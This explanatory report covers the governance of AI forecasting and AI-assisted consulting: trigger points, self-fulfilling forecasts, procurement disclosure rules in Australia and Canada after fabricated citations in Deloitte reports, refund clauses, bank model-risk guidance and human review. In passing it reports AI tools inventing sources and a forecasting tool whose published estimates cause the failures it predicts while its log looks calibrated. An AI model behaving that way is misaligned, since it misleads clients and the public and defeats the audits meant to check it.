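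A firm should choose its trigger point, the probability at which it will act, before it sees the forecast. For the hedge, this is the cost divided by the loss avoided, or 10%. Without a trigger point, a manager who doesn't want to pay can dismiss a 12% forecast as "still unlikely". Verbal forecasts make this easier. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports Tetlock's complaint that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

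Forecasts of 9% and 11% lead to opposite decisions when they fall on either side of a trigger. If nobody has manipulated the forecast, a wrong decision this close to the trigger costs little, because at a real probability of 11% the hedge saves only $100,000 on average. But someone who knows the trigger can change the decision by moving the forecast just two points, so firms should keep their triggers confidential.

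For large decisions, a firm could respond to crossing the trigger by reviewing the newest evidence instead of buying automatically. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argued at the same event as Tetlock that prediction should lead up to a decision, and that a human should be responsible for what happens next.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An audit log is a fair test of a forecast only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy*, a book about prediction and power. She argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Predictions can therefore be attempts to shape the future, and Harford is uneasy about very accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control.

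Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month. A well-known forecasting tool publishes an estimate of 60%, depositors withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 60%. If this happened with many banks, about 60% of them would fail and the tool's logged forecasts would look perfectly calibrated, although the tool had caused most of the failures.

If a government acts on a famine warning and prevents the famine, the log records the warning as a poor forecast. Kayyem judges disaster management by the harm that officials avoid, which a Brier score can't measure.

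A firm can record which forecasts anyone published or acted on before the outcome, and score them separately. It should also ask whether the vendor, its owners or its other clients profit from a particular outcome. These steps show where the firm's log of forecasts is least trustworthy, but not what would have happened without a given forecast.

### Disclosure rules in Australia and Canada

Deloitte's staff used AI for more than the code analysis that Australia's employment department had agreed to. New Australian contract terms address such use beyond what was agreed. An email from the Department of Finance describes changes to the templates for two panels through which agencies hire consultants and other workers. Agencies now either refuse or consent to a supplier's use of AI. If an agency consents, the supplier must explain which systems it will use, how, and to what extent. The supplier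 may use only systems that the agency has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

The government published its model clauses before the scandal, on March 17, 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. Deloitte's contract had begun three months earlier, and the firm delivered its final report four months later. The Department of Finance's May 2026 brief, *APS AI Plan*, confirms that suppliers on the two panels must disclose planned AI use. The department was still updating the clauses for standard government contracts at that time.

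Wider rules on suppliers' conduct may miss smaller contracts. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) explains that if a supplier breaches a code of conduct, agencies can cancel its contract or exclude it from bidding. The finance minister reports twice a year on breaches in consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, and the first three reports listed none. Deloitte's contract, worth about A$440,000, was too small to be included. A proposed register of seriously underperforming suppliers would cover only strategic digital contracts and those above A$4 million, though the government has asked whether to extend it.

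The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates on December 2, 2025, days after a local news outlet exposed false citations in Deloitte's health report. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that bidders must disclose any intended use of AI before the government awards a contract. CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that the province can also audit a company's use of AI. The audit power matters because disclosure alone relies on the supplier being honest and knowing what its staff do.

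None of these governments appears to have published figures on whether errors have fallen. The rules also create work. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* notes that Australia's clauses require suppliers to monitor their supply chains, including subcontractors.

Banning AI altogether could leave an agency worse off, because it may lose many bidders or encourage some to hide their use of AI. In an early 2026 survey by the UK's Management Consultancies Association, reported by Raconteur, 76% of firms used AI for research and about two-thirds used it to write content.

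### Refunds and liability

A refund clause gives a consultancy a reason to find errors before its client does, but a small refund may not be enough. Suppose a thorough source check costs A$5,000 and cuts the chance of invented sources in a report from 10% to 1%. If the client always finds the invented sources and demands about A$97,600, the amount Deloitte refunded, the check saves the consultancy about A$8,800 in refunds on average. If the client finds them only half the time, the check saves about A$4,400, which is less than it costs. In that case, a clause that refunds the full A$440,000 fee would raise the saving to A$19,800.

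Damage to a firm's reputation adds to the incentive, and the publicity around these cases has probably done so. Suppliers would charge more to accept the risk of a full refund. The department's summary of Australia's new AI terms lists no automatic refund, so an agency that wants one should negotiate it before signing.

A company that enters a market because of an invented statistic can lose far more than the consultant's fee, so even a full refund may cover little of the harm. Only a liability clause would cover the rest, and such a clause is worth less if the supplier can't pay. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report that found large gaps in standard insurance policies, while US lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025.

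### What financial supervisors require of models

Banks have long used models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and supervisors have standards for testing them. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends much of what a buyer of forecasts would want:

- The bank normally validates a model before first use, including one it buys from a vendor that keeps the code secret.
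- It compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and considers recalibration or redevelopment if they keep diverging.
- Experts who are independent of the developers, and influential enough to get changes made, challenge the model.
- The bank looks for data or assumptions that several models share, because one fault could affect them all.

But the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes a series of actions on its own. The agencies call both novel and rapidly evolving. A bank therefore has detailed advice on testing a conventional statistical model that estimates the risk of war, but has to rely on its general risk controls if it asks a language model for the same estimate. The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three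 agencies, announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

Britain's principles are broader in that they apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. But they are also narrower, because the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits them to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Most financial firms at meetings with the regulator saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), though they aren't neutral because they would have to pay to comply.

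International standards are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, proposed 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. They include human oversight and performance monitoring, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (2026) also asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI. None of these standards apply to a shipping company or a foreign ministry, though either could adopt them.

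### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England issued several warnings about different AI risks in 2026. The most relevant to forecasting is in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One reason was that firms thought the systems were too hard to interpret and predict. But the committee expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly, as firms used AI more, and it asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

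The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and make a crisis worse. This is a larger version of the problem that arises when many firms read the same false story. A single firm's audit log won't reveal that firms hold similar positions, because each firm sees only its own forecasts.

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) argued that keeping a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub to simulate how AI agents might act as a herd. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a crash.

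The Bank's July warning was more about AI as an investment. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes the Bank's concerns about share prices, borrowing and cyberattacks. In September the governor, Andrew Bailey, argued for understanding and testing AI before regulating it, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. No one claims in these warnings that overconfident AI forecasts have already caused large losses.

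### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its strictest requirements to AI systems with listed high-risk uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness or pricing their life insurance. The list doesn't include forecasting wars and markets or drafting consulting reports, so the requirements probably don't apply to most forecasting and advisory tools. They could still apply to a tool if an authority used it to assess individuals, for instance to estimate the security risk that a visa applicant poses.

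The Act also requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so a paper might be exempt even if its reviewer never opened the sources.

### When review isn't worth its cost

Many of these safeguards depend on a human reviewer, but reviewers often approve work without properly checking it, especially after a run of good forecasts. A firm can use its log to see how often reviewers change a forecast and whether their changes improve it. It can also plant a false citation in some internal drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes any they miss before anyone relies on the drafts.

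Checking can also use up the time the tool saved. The US guidance suggests matching the effort to the stakes, so that a bank does no more than monitor the models that matter little to its business. A source check that costs $600, say, and has a 2% chance of preventing a bad decision is worth doing only if that decision would cost more than $30,000.

The hardest objection to answer is that human caution does harm when the tool is better than the people who check it. If a sceptical reviewer lowers a correct probability of 12% to 8%, for instance, the firm skips a hedge it should have bought. Tetlock, who has spent decades studying human forecasters, finds it strange to put so much effort into improving human judgment when AI may soon match or beat the best forecasters.

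A good average record doesn't show that a tool can be used without review, because a reviewer might still catch a fabricated article that the tool has treated as real. A firm that makes hundreds of small decisions a year can test whether review is worthwhile by following the tool without review on a random half of them, reviewing the other half, and comparing the results, including the cost of the reviewers' time.
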